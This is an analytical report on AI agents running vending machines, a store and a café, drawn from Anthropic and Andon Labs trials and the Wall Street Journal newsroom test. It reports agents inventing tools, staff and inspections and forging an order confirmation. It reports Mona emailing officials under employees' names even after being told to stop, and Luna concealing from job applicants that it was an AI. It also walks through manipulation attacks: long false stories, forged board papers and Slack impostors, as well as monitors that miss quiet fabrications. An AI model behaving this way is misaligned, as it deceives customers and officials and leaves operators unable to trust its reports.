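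Backlund thought that Claudius usually resisted tricks of one or two messages, but always eventually accepted a story that a customer built up over ten or more. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the election, where each step was small and the last one made a human the head of the business.

An employee claimed to have seen several people taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging them to demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then offered the employee a job as the shop's security officer at $10 an hour.

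Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was illegal. California's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour in 2025. Claudius backed down and said the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway. The offer made little sense even at $10 an hour. A cheap lock would have done more for the shop, and a guard on an eight-hour shift would have cost $80 a day, which is the profit on sixteen of the $15 items.

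### The other office machines

Anthropic's shop was one of several. Andon Labs reports that by the end of August 2025 its seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, had brought in more than $14,000 in sales from over 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in to help. The steady profits at Anthropic's shop came later, starting in October.

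One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, lost $49,000 on paper, according to Andon Labs. It launched a "Happy Hour" to increase sales and priced everything at $1, including special orders and a Tesla Cybertruck. When a customer found nothing in stock that he wanted, the agent offered him $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of those. The agent first misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, but the customer asked it to do the maths properly and it agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

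This agent started the Happy Hour without being talked into it, and customers then made the mistake much worse. One customer had also persuaded it to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and Andon Labs thought it gave those scores far more weight than profit. It recognized the problem only after someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance, estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, and eventually cancelled them, which a real shop could not have done after delivering the goods.

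Other agents made things up to keep customers happy. One, running on GPT-5, described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that it didn't have, and kept claiming to have it when Backlund challenged it. Another invented a four-person pricing team, with names, and summarized a safety inspection that never took place. Backlund also recalled an agent that told a customer an order was on its way when it hadn't placed it. When asked for the confirmation, the agent wrote a fake one, emailed it to itself and forwarded it. This is a serious problem for operators, because an agent's own reports are often the easiest way to find out how the shop is doing.

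Andon Labs looked for signs that agents were trying to gain power and found little to worry about. The agents did not resist being shut down, and in the one deployment that had a CEO, the other agents never tried to get around its decisions. The CEO did use alarming language when Andon's staff took more than half an hour to process some refunds. In its reasoning, it wrote repeatedly in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse", and it created many pointless notes and tasks.

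One security failure came mostly from the software around the model, which showed agents only the display name of each Slack user. Some users exploited this by making a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and convincing an agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. With only the name to go on, even a suspicious agent couldn't have told the impostor from the employee. The shop lost nothing because a person had to make the final purchase and didn't. A similar human check caught an email to MIT in which an agent tried to license new language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend.

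Andon Labs also had other models monitor the agents for misbehaviour. To save money, these monitors read only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often could not tell whether an agent's claims were true. A monitor would probably notice messages about the nuclear apocalypse, but it could easily miss a polite message about an order that didn't exist.

The office machines may have improved a good deal since then. In June 2026, Petersson said Anthropic's machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he now doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no figures, and he runs the company that builds these agents.

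Fortune's test of an Andon agent that summer had mixed results. About 25 of the magazine's journalists asked the agent to buy supplies for a conference and tried to make it fail. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that told it to treat a request as officially approved. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. The refusals are encouraging, though most of the examples involve goods that any shop might refuse to supply, and Claudius had turned down drugs even when it was giving away tungsten cubes. The false purchase records look much more like Claudius's earlier mistakes.

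Anthropic's shop was quieter in late 2025, but that may have been partly because employees were losing interest after many months of testing it. They had tried to buy gold bars below the market price and had persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. Anthropic then gave the agents to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had not yet tested them.

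## The Wall Street Journal newsroom, late 2025

Anthropic wanted to test Claudius in "an adversarial environment we didn't control". In mid-November 2025, Joanna Stern, a technology columnist, agreed to put a machine in The Wall Street Journal's New York newsroom for what became a three-week trial. The newsroom got Anthropic's two set-ups one after the other, so the same customers could attack both. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Stern's article for the Journal, is the main record of the trial, and most other reports retell it.

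### The machine and its two versions

The machine was a cabinet with a large fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern bolted a makeshift security camera on top. Customers tapped the item they were taking and paid by card or phone. Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the stock. Claudius's stock records came only from her log and the customers' taps, so if someone took a drink without tapping, the records still showed it in the fridge.

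A shop that runs on an honour system depends on the price on the screen, because that is what honest customers pay. Claudius could change the kiosk's prices directly, without anyone's approval.

The shop started with $1,000, and Claudius had instructions in its system prompt to make a profit by selling popular products that it could buy from wholesalers. Journalists requested products and haggled over prices on Slack. When Stern suggested a brand of beef stick, Claudius agreed within the same minute and said it would order after finishing its research.

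| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supervising agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| Buying stock | Stern had to approve every purchase | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| Setting prices | Claudius, without human approval | The two agents, without human approval |
| In use | About one week | About two weeks |

### How the first version came to give everything away

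At first only a few journalists were in the Slack channel, and Claudius was strict. It said it would not order PlayStation 5s "under any conditions". It refused to sell cigarettes because that requires a licence and age checks, and it raised concerns about selling underwear in an office.

Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After they had exchanged more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", in which everything in the machine would be free for two hours the following Monday. It described the event as research into how people behave in a market without prices.

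Long's story was false context, and it was also a poor reason to give anything away, because Soviet vending machines charged too, usually one kopek for plain soda water and three for soda with syrup.

Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, then made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and told Claudius that it had broken the rule. He demanded that Claudius "stop charging for goods", and it set every price to zero, although the free-for-all had been meant to end within a day.

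Even if Barry's rule had been real, it wouldn't have justified giving away crisps. A shop that has revealed someone's name should delete the message and perhaps apologise. Claudius could have refused both Long and Barry without checking any facts, by asking what their stories had to do with its prices.

Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live betta fish and several bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. All of them arrived, and Claudius gave them away. It also told a journalist it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her there one morning looking for it.

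Claudius also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear during the trial, so its early refusals apparently didn't last. In Anthropic's office, the agent had refused to supply drugs while it gave way on prices, which suggested that it held to its refusals more firmly when it had legal grounds for them. But in the Journal newsroom, it offered to get cigarettes even though the good legal reasons it had given for not selling them still applied. Stern doesn't report that any cigarettes arrived, and the offer alone doesn't show that Claudius would have delivered them.

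### What the human approval step did

Stern had to approve every purchase while the first version was running, yet the console, the fish and the wine all reached the newsroom. She writes that Claudius approved them but doesn't explain what she did about them.

The columnist probably let the orders through. Her job was to find out what the agent would do, and her article was better if it bought a fish than if she cancelled the order. That was reasonable, since Anthropic had invited the newsroom to look for weaknesses, but it makes the trial poor evidence about whether human approval protects a shop. Approval prevents a loss only when the person approving wants to prevent it. When an impostor persuaded one of Andon Labs' agents to sell him $5 MacBooks, the staff did want to prevent the loss, and the shop lost nothing.

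Even a strict approver could not have prevented the free-for-all, because Stern's approval covered purchases and Claudius needed nobody's approval to change a price.

### The forged board papers

After about a week, Anthropic's second version replaced the first. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent that had approved most requests for leniency in Anthropic's own shops, started well in the newsroom. It wrote that it had stopped the free promotion and would wait for sales. Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special orders.

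Long returned with forged documents. One PDF appeared to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation, registered in Delaware, with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She also wrote notes of a board meeting that never took place and named people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending.

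Claudius told Seymour Cash in their private channel that Long had posted "what appear to be fabricated board meeting notes" and called this a fraud attempt. Seymour Cash told Claudius to make Long get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record. If she couldn't, Claudius was to say publicly that the notes were fabricated. Claudius was also not to follow any instructions based on the notes until a board member had confirmed them.

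The agents kept discussing the matter, and Seymour Cash went into what Stern calls a "tailspin". Then it accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine was free again.

The messages that The Wall Street Journal printed show that Claudius spotted the forged resolution, but the shop still gave away its stock. A model that is better at spotting forgeries might therefore not prevent a repeat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that both agents accepted the resolution "without question", which the messages contradict.

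The check that Seymour Cash ordered was also flawed. The four people who could confirm the meeting were Rob, Ashley, Caitlin and Joanna. Seymour Cash presumably took these names from Long's notes, in which case it was relying on the suspect document to tell it who was on the board. Rob was presumably Rob Barry, who had invented a company rule the week before, and Joanna was Stern. Any of them could have exposed the forgery by answering honestly, but they were also customers and would get free snacks if they lied. Asking Andon Labs would have been much safer, because it had set up the shop and would have known whether the shop had a board.

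Stern doesn't say whether anyone confirmed the meeting. If someone did, Seymour Cash followed its own rule, and the rule was bad. Her description of a tailspin makes it more likely that nobody did and that the agent dropped a fairly good rule after talking about it for too long, though she doesn't quote the messages in which it gave way. A better list of people to ask would have fixed only the bad rule. To stop the agent from dropping a good one, the operator would have needed a control outside the conversation, such as software that blocked price cuts until Andon Labs had agreed.

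The agents could also have obeyed the forged papers without giving goods away. To suspend for-profit vending, they could have switched off the kiosk until the board met again. And under Delaware law a public-benefit corporation is still a for-profit company, so Claudius could have kept charging for crisps even if the certificate had been genuine. As with Barry's rule, the agents accepted a false claim and then chose the most expensive way to comply with it.

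### Why the $80 limit did not help

Unlike the first version, the second let Claudius buy things without asking, up to $80 per order. A new console cost around $500, so Claudius still couldn't have bought one without approval. But the limit couldn't prevent losses in a free-for-all, because the shop could lose money without ordering anything.

When every price is zero, the shop loses whatever its customers take. Suppose that when Seymour Cash gave in, the machine held snacks that had cost $400 (Stern doesn't give the real figure). Customers could empty it, and the shop would lose $400 without Claudius spending anything. Claudius could then restock with five orders of $80, each within its limit, and lose another $400 if the prices were still zero. Twelve such orders would come to $960, nearly all of the shop's starting balance.

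So the limit would have slowed the losses on new stock, but it didn't protect the stock already in the machine. The shop also needed a limit on prices to protect that stock. If the kiosk had blocked any price below cost, customers would have seen a price on the screen no matter how many free-for-alls Claudius announced.

Long's papers targeted the shop's main protection against low prices, which was Seymour Cash's authority to refuse them. That authority existed only in the text that the two agents read, so Long could attack it by adding more text. The payment software probably enforced the $80 limit, and if so, no document she posted on Slack could have raised it.

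### How much the shop lost

The headline of Stern's article puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, but she writes in the text that Claudius was more than $1,000 "in the red" by the time it had given away the console, the fish and the wine.

The newsroom returned the console, which probably explains most of the difference. If the shop had lost a little over $1,000 and got about $500 back, its final loss would be between $500 and $600, which fits the headline.

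This assumes that "in the red" means the shop had lost more than $1,000 in total, which is the more likely reading. If the phrase meant that the shop's balance had fallen from $1,000 to below minus $1,000, the loss would be more than $2,000, and the refund on one console would not bring it down to hundreds of dollars.

Even the smaller figure means the shop had lost more than its $1,000 starting balance, so it must have spent or owed more than it had. The balance therefore can't have been a hard limit on the shop's losses, although an operator might easily have assumed it was.

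Other accounts don't establish how much the shop lost. The Decoder reports losses above $1,000 over the three weeks, but Stern gives that figure for the first version, before Seymour Cash was added. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, uses the same figure in an AI-generated summary that covers both offices and newsrooms. Neither figure seems to come from a separate count. Stern gives no figure for the second version's losses, so there is no way to tell whether the better model and the supervisor saved the shop any money.

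### Was it the full context window?

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window filled up and it lost track of its goals.

The order of events fits this explanation, since both versions were strict at first and gave in later. But the attacks also became harder to resist in the meantime. The first version went from a handful of customers to nearly 70. The second faced people who had already practised on the first, and Long had spent hours with Claudius before she forged anything. The Vending-Bench simulations also give the explanation little support, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between a full context window and the start of a failure.

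The agents' response to the forged papers is particularly hard to explain by forgetting. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to act on them, then gave in at the end of the same discussion. The instruction was recent, so it was probably still in the context window, though many later messages may have buried it. A fairly easy test would be to give the same papers to fresh copies of both agents with almost nothing in their context windows. If they also gave in after a long argument, forgetting would be a poor explanation. Neither company has published such a test.

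Logan Graham of Anthropic offered another partial explanation when he told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models available to Claude's users. This might help explain the offers of stun guns and cigarettes, if the missing guardrails covered dangerous or restricted goods. The free snacks are harder to explain this way, because developers have little reason to teach a public chatbot to protect a shop's margins.

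### A disaster or a useful test

Stern thought the trial was "a complete disaster", but Graham was delighted with it. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen" (red teamers look for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail). He saw each failure as something Anthropic could now fix. He said earlier models would have done far worse, and that he expected Claudius or a model like it to make people a lot of money one day.

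Stern is right about the business. Both versions ended with everything free, and an owner who expected a profit would have closed the shop in the first week.

Graham is right that the trial taught Anthropic something, because it showed that an agent can correctly call a document a fraud and still obey it. His claim of progress is harder to check. The second version faced a more elaborate attack than the first and restored order for a while before it failed, but Stern doesn't say how long it held out, and the attackers changed along with the model.

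Anthropic's own shops, which used the same model and the same supervising agent, were making steady profits by then. Their customers were different. Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pushing for deals, while the journalists had just started and needed material for an article. The prompts and products may also have differed.

If the customers account for most of the difference, an operator can learn little from a profitable record with friendly customers about how the shop will do when someone tries to cheat it. That needn't take many people. Long played the main part in both collapses, and she needed only patience and some paperwork that looked to Stern obviously AI-generated. Few people would go to that trouble for a bag of crisps, but the same effort would be very well paid at a shop that sold laptops.

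The agent that rejected the forged hotel letter in Fortune's 2026 test may have been harder to persuade, but Claudius had also rejected Long's papers at first. Lichtenberg doesn't describe anyone arguing with the Fortune agent for hours afterwards, so it's unclear whether it would have kept refusing any longer than Seymour Cash did.

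## A rented store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public and put an agent in charge of each. Andon Market sells books, candles, games and art prints in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and Andon Café serves coffee in Stockholm. Both have to cover rent and wages, whereas the office machines and the newsroom kiosk paid no rent and served mostly customers who knew they were part of a test. The store had not made a profit as of August, nor had the café as of November, and customers played very little part in the losses.

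### What Luna decided and what Andon Labs kept

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the store at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the task of running a shop at a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the news site Observer.

Luna found contractors on the review site Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian site Bzh.life's summary of a Bloomberg article. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that doing so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

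Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the store opened, gives examples of decisions that no human approved first. They include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, changes to staff schedules, and consignment deals with artists. Under a consignment deal, the store pays the artist only when a piece sells, so it isn't left owning art that nobody wants. Luna took broken tools, missing capabilities and doubts about strategy to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs.

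| Matter | Luna | Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Decided | Could step in |
| Premises | Designed the interior and hired contractors | Signed the lease and obtained the permits |
| Staff | Interviewed, chose and scheduled them | Is their legal employer and guarantees their pay |
| Cancelled shifts | Could cancel a shift | Sorted out the worker's pay |
| Dismissal | Made a recommendation | Reviewed it and carried it out |
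| The model itself | No say | Chose it and plans to replace it as better ones appear |

The post also claims that Luna owns the outcomes and that a failure would be Luna's own. Legally, Andon Labs would be responsible. As the company that signed the lease, it owes $270,000 in rent alone over three years, nearly three times Luna's whole budget.

Luna made most of the everyday decisions, but people at Andon Labs kept the ones that could have exposed the company to legal action. The table suggests that Petersson was exaggerating when he told Fortune in June, as Lichtenberg reports, that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker.

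### Sales against rent

The store had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to Bzh.life, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says Luna had spent about $13,000. Those claims differ because some of the money had presumably gone into candles the store had not yet sold.

Luna estimated that the store needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. Later that spring, it put operating costs at roughly $14,300 a month, against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. That revenue works out at between $197 and $263 a day and the rent at about $247, so sales roughly covered the rent and left little or nothing for the staff, the stock or the model.

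The $500 estimate was probably too low. San Francisco's minimum wage that spring was $19.18 an hour, so two people working 40 hours a week would cost at least $6,600 a month. Adding the rent gives about $14,100, which is nearly the whole of Luna's $14,300. Unless someone else was paying the wages, that figure can hardly include the cost of the goods. If *F* is the monthly cost of keeping the store open and *m* is the share of each sale that remains after paying for the goods, then

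break-even sales = *F* / *m*

If a shop sells goods for twice what it paid, *m* is one half. With $14,300 a month in other costs, it would need $28,600 in monthly sales to break even, or about $940 a day. Luna's $500 a day is close to $14,300 divided by the days in a month, which would be enough only if the books and candles had cost nothing.

At the spring rate, the store was losing between $6,300 and $8,300 a month even before any such correction. If $87,000 of the budget remained, that money would cover the losses for ten to fourteen months of a 36-month lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the store still had no profit four months after it opened.

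### Candles, tea and a loose coaster

Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering candles, and also lists missing price tags, unclear pricing and scheduling errors. It says Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the store sells no tea. Luna at first scheduled too few people for the busy weekend shifts, and changed this after talking to the staff.

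Nobody pressured the AI into these mistakes, and most were cheap individually. Candles don't spoil, but money tied up in them can't go toward rent. The store loses a sale when an item has no price tag and the customer is too shy or busy to ask.

The clerks also protected the store from some of Luna's mistakes. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk named Felix, who sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Felix called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but said it was almost as if he were running the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

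If he is right, the store's results partly reflect Felix. They also partly reflect the location and the concept. When he spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything, which better scheduling would not have done much to change.

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. The person had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the store closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but didn't apply it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but the worker kept coming late.

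Eventually Andon Labs staff stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had mysteriously "disappeared from Luna's memory". But Luna found the rules when someone told it to look, so they were apparently still stored somewhere. This resembles the simulated shopkeeper that wrote long notes and never read them again. A simple program that counted late arrivals and showed Luna the policy after the third one would probably have fixed the problem, but more space for notes would not.

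Barmann thought Luna's human makers had led it to the decision, and he has a point. Asking whether someone who is late three times out of four is "still a good fit" more or less suggests the answer. Since Andon Labs' earlier agents tended to agree with whoever was writing to them, Luna's recommendation is weak evidence that it could judge the case alone. Andon Labs could have learned more by giving fresh copies of Luna the same attendance record and a neutral question.

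Luna had tolerated one worker's lateness for months. It then recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

### Did anyone talk Luna into a bad deal?

None of these accounts describes a customer or supplier persuading Luna to charge too little or pay too much. In the closest case, the same worker who had been late asked to go and buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then reversed its decision, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the worker said they were going to the shops, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to mind the store.

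Luna was firmer here than Claudius had been with discount codes, since it reversed a concession without anyone showing it a statute or a balance sheet. But it couldn't enforce the reversal, because the worker was in the store with access to the card and Luna could only send messages. A spending limit on the card would have worked better than Luna's messages in capital letters.

No scams were reported, but some may have happened, since a supplier who gets a good price out of Luna has reason to keep quiet. Ordinary shoppers, though, may not have tried very hard to get a cheaper candle.

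### The café's first weeks

The agent in Stockholm is called Mona, and it first ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the practical details itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas. As in San Francisco, Andon Labs is their legal employer. Lichtenberg reports that the café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, which reflects well on Andon Labs as the employer but is little evidence of how well Mona manages.

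The café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week, according to a report by the news agency AFP carried by the Greek site Newsbeast. Backlund put that week's sales at 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068. If the café opened every day, each customer spent only 18 to 29 kronor on average, less than a latte usually costs in Stockholm, so many of them probably came just to look.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, after two weeks. If that figure includes the payments from two unusual deals, they made up 27% of it. One man paid $952 for 300 coffees that others could claim for free with a code, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

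Neither deal looks like a mistake. Renaming a pastry costs almost nothing, and $3.17 a cup should at least cover the beans and milk. But the man paid before the café had made the coffees, so the $952 was closer to a debt than to income until people claimed their drinks.

Mona also accepted promotional offers and lost money on one event in return for exposure, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, a brief digest of company announcements. People who don't want to pay often offer exposure instead, so Mona may have been talked into the deal. But the digest doesn't include who proposed the event or what it cost, and a new café might sensibly pay for publicity.

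### Where the café's money went

The café's sales had passed $5,700 by some point in May, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000, according to an Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs.

A reporter who visited in June saw a worse balance on the café's wall screen, 18,486 kronor. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives the starting budget as 300,000 kronor on 15 March, so the balance had fallen 93.8% in under three months. That budget doesn't match the $21,000 in the other account, which was only about 200,000 kronor at that spring's exchange rate. Perhaps Andon Labs added another 100,000 in between, though neither account mentions it.

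Some of the missing money may not have been lost. Mona's early tasks included paying a deposit of $13,000, or roughly 120,000 kronor. If the deposit came out of the stake and will be refunded when Andon Labs leaves, it accounts for more than two fifths of the missing money. The rest still had to cover rent, wages, equipment and Mona's purchases.

Mona's strange purchases became famous. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* (Dagens PS) also reports ten litres of oil and nine litres of canned coconut milk. The baristas put the strangest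 purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that Mona completely forgets an old order once it drops out of the window. This could explain why Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It doesn't explain why Mona bought eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them.

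Some of the ridiculed purchases were also less foolish than they sound. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, which don't spoil and would last 75 to 120 days if each of 50 to 80 daily customers took one. The order became absurd only after the customers stopped coming.

Bread was a more serious problem, because it has to arrive on the right day. Mona sometimes ordered too much and sometimes too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then placed expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off. According to Business Today (2026), Mona wakes up about every half hour to read its messages and make decisions. That is often enough to meet a wholesaler's deadline if something reminds Mona of it.

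Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply to a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under a different colleague's name. This may not have cost the café anything, but Andon Labs and the employees would have had to answer for it if the officials had objected. If the email software had added "Mona, AI agent" to the bottom of every message, the officials would at least have known who was writing.

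### How the café ran out of food

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, found the new Mona much more controlling. It double-checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. When the Nextgov/FCW reporter tried to order a cinnamon bun, Grzelczak said Mona hadn't bought any. Most of the rest of the menu was also unavailable.

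Mona did sometimes respond to good arguments. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. When he told it the sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, it agreed to stop having them made that way. This isn't persuasion by the definition used so far, because he gave Mona a new fact that justified the change.

The café was still not making a profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the token costs, the price of the text the model reads and writes, matched or exceeded revenue. Anthropic had argued after its first shop that an AI manager need only match a human at a lower cost, but running this one could use up a day's revenue, leaving nothing to pay for the coffee.

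Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a November visit, gives one reason for the lack of customers. Over the summer, the café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

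Mona had reduced waste to zero, but a café should expect to throw some buns away. Suppose that a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 40, and that an unsold one is worth nothing the next day. One more bun is worth ordering whenever

chance of selling it > cost / price = 15 / 40 = 37.5%

The café would make money on average even if it threw away half of the extra buns it ordered under this rule. The rule also leaves out the coffee a customer buys with the bun, which makes a little waste even more worthwhile.

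Mona bought too much when it ran on Gemini and almost nothing when it ran on OpenAI's models. The change of model may explain the difference, but so may the café's shortage of money. The café had 18,486 kronor left in June, so even a good manager would have ordered less. Some customers may also have stopped coming because the novelty wore off, which would make it more important to keep buns in stock.

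### Is it all publicity?

Barmann writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except as a "marketing tool" for its maker, Andon Labs, and admits that his article helps with the marketing. Andon Labs says it has no plans for a chain of AI-run shops. It believes such businesses are coming anyway and wants to run them first, while monitoring every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have.

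Andon Labs' main customers are AI developers who want to know how well their models work on their own, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, so an entertaining failure is both research and advertising for the company. The losses are also small for a marketing budget, so Andon Labs could be keeping the store open without expecting a profit.

The publicity makes the results harder to interpret. Curious visitors push up early sales, according to the post in Luna's name, and an ordinary shop wouldn't get them. Andon Labs also chooses which stories to tell. When someone online asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans, Andon Market replied with a post containing a description and a few examples. Such logs would answer the sceptics better than more interviews with Luna.

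The company published many of its best-known failures on its own blog, so it presumably isn't hiding them. Backlund worries that people who hear only about the eggs will miss how capable the agents are. He is right that finding contractors for the premises, permits and staff is impressive for a language model, but the café's income still depends on selling food.

### The platform for other companies

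In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering others the software behind its businesses. Pion, a research preview with a waiting list, gives agents access to email, a phone, a bank account, a web browser and secure computers. The company describes it as "designed to run any company fully autonomously". Slashdot's account of the launch includes no price and no information about who covers the loss when an agent orders too much stock.

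Andon Labs says it wants to see many more real-world experiments than it could run itself. That is reasonable, and businesses with more ordinary products and fewer visiting journalists might be more informative than a gift shop. But customers who use Pion will need to provide whatever Andon Labs' staff have been providing in San Francisco and Stockholm. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the company calls safety from humans in the loop, meaning people who check what an agent does, "a mirage", yet in its own store a human told Luna to read the handbook.

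## Simulated vending businesses with dishonest suppliers and rivals

The store and the café dealt mostly with honest people, so they are poor evidence of how an agent copes with a supplier who lies to it. Andon Labs tests this in its Vending-Bench simulations, which have included some dishonest wholesalers since late 2025. Some models believe the wholesalers' lies, and some act dishonestly themselves.

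### The first version and its breakdowns

In the original Vending-Bench of February 2025, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate its vending machine. It searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them, and another language model, GPT-4o, wrote their replies using real information about those companies. A formula determined how much customers bought. GPT-4o gave each product a reference price, a number of daily sales at that price and an *elasticity*, which measures how strongly sales react to a change in price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulator then adjusted sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products in the machine.

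Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and also had one person do the job through a chat window for five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,217.93 and OpenAI's o3-mini with an average of $906.86, while the person ended with $844.05.

The runs weren't equally long, though. The person's run lasted 67 simulated days and made about $5.14 a day. On average, o3-mini kept selling for 86 days, so its runs lasted at least that long and it made at most $4.73 a day. It finished ahead of the person only because it had more time. Sonnet would have made more per day than the person even if all its runs had lasted 222 days, as o3-mini's longest did.

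Some of Sonnet's runs were also far worse than its average, and in the worst it sold nothing. The trouble usually started when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods arrived. Instead of checking again in the afternoon, Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a wholesaler had kept its money, demanded $30,926.50 and gave him one second to pay. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool requests in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, so nothing happened.

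The agents made all of these mistakes even though nobody in the simulation was trying to trick them. When Backlund and Petersson varied how much text GPT-4o mini could see at once, the agents that could see more did worse.

### Version 2 and the Arena

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The starting balance and daily fee stayed the same, but the business now runs for a simulated year, with fees totaling $730. Epoch AI lists other additions, including suppliers who work against the agent, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who want refunds. A supplier might charge far too much, change the terms after the agent agrees to them, or go out of business.

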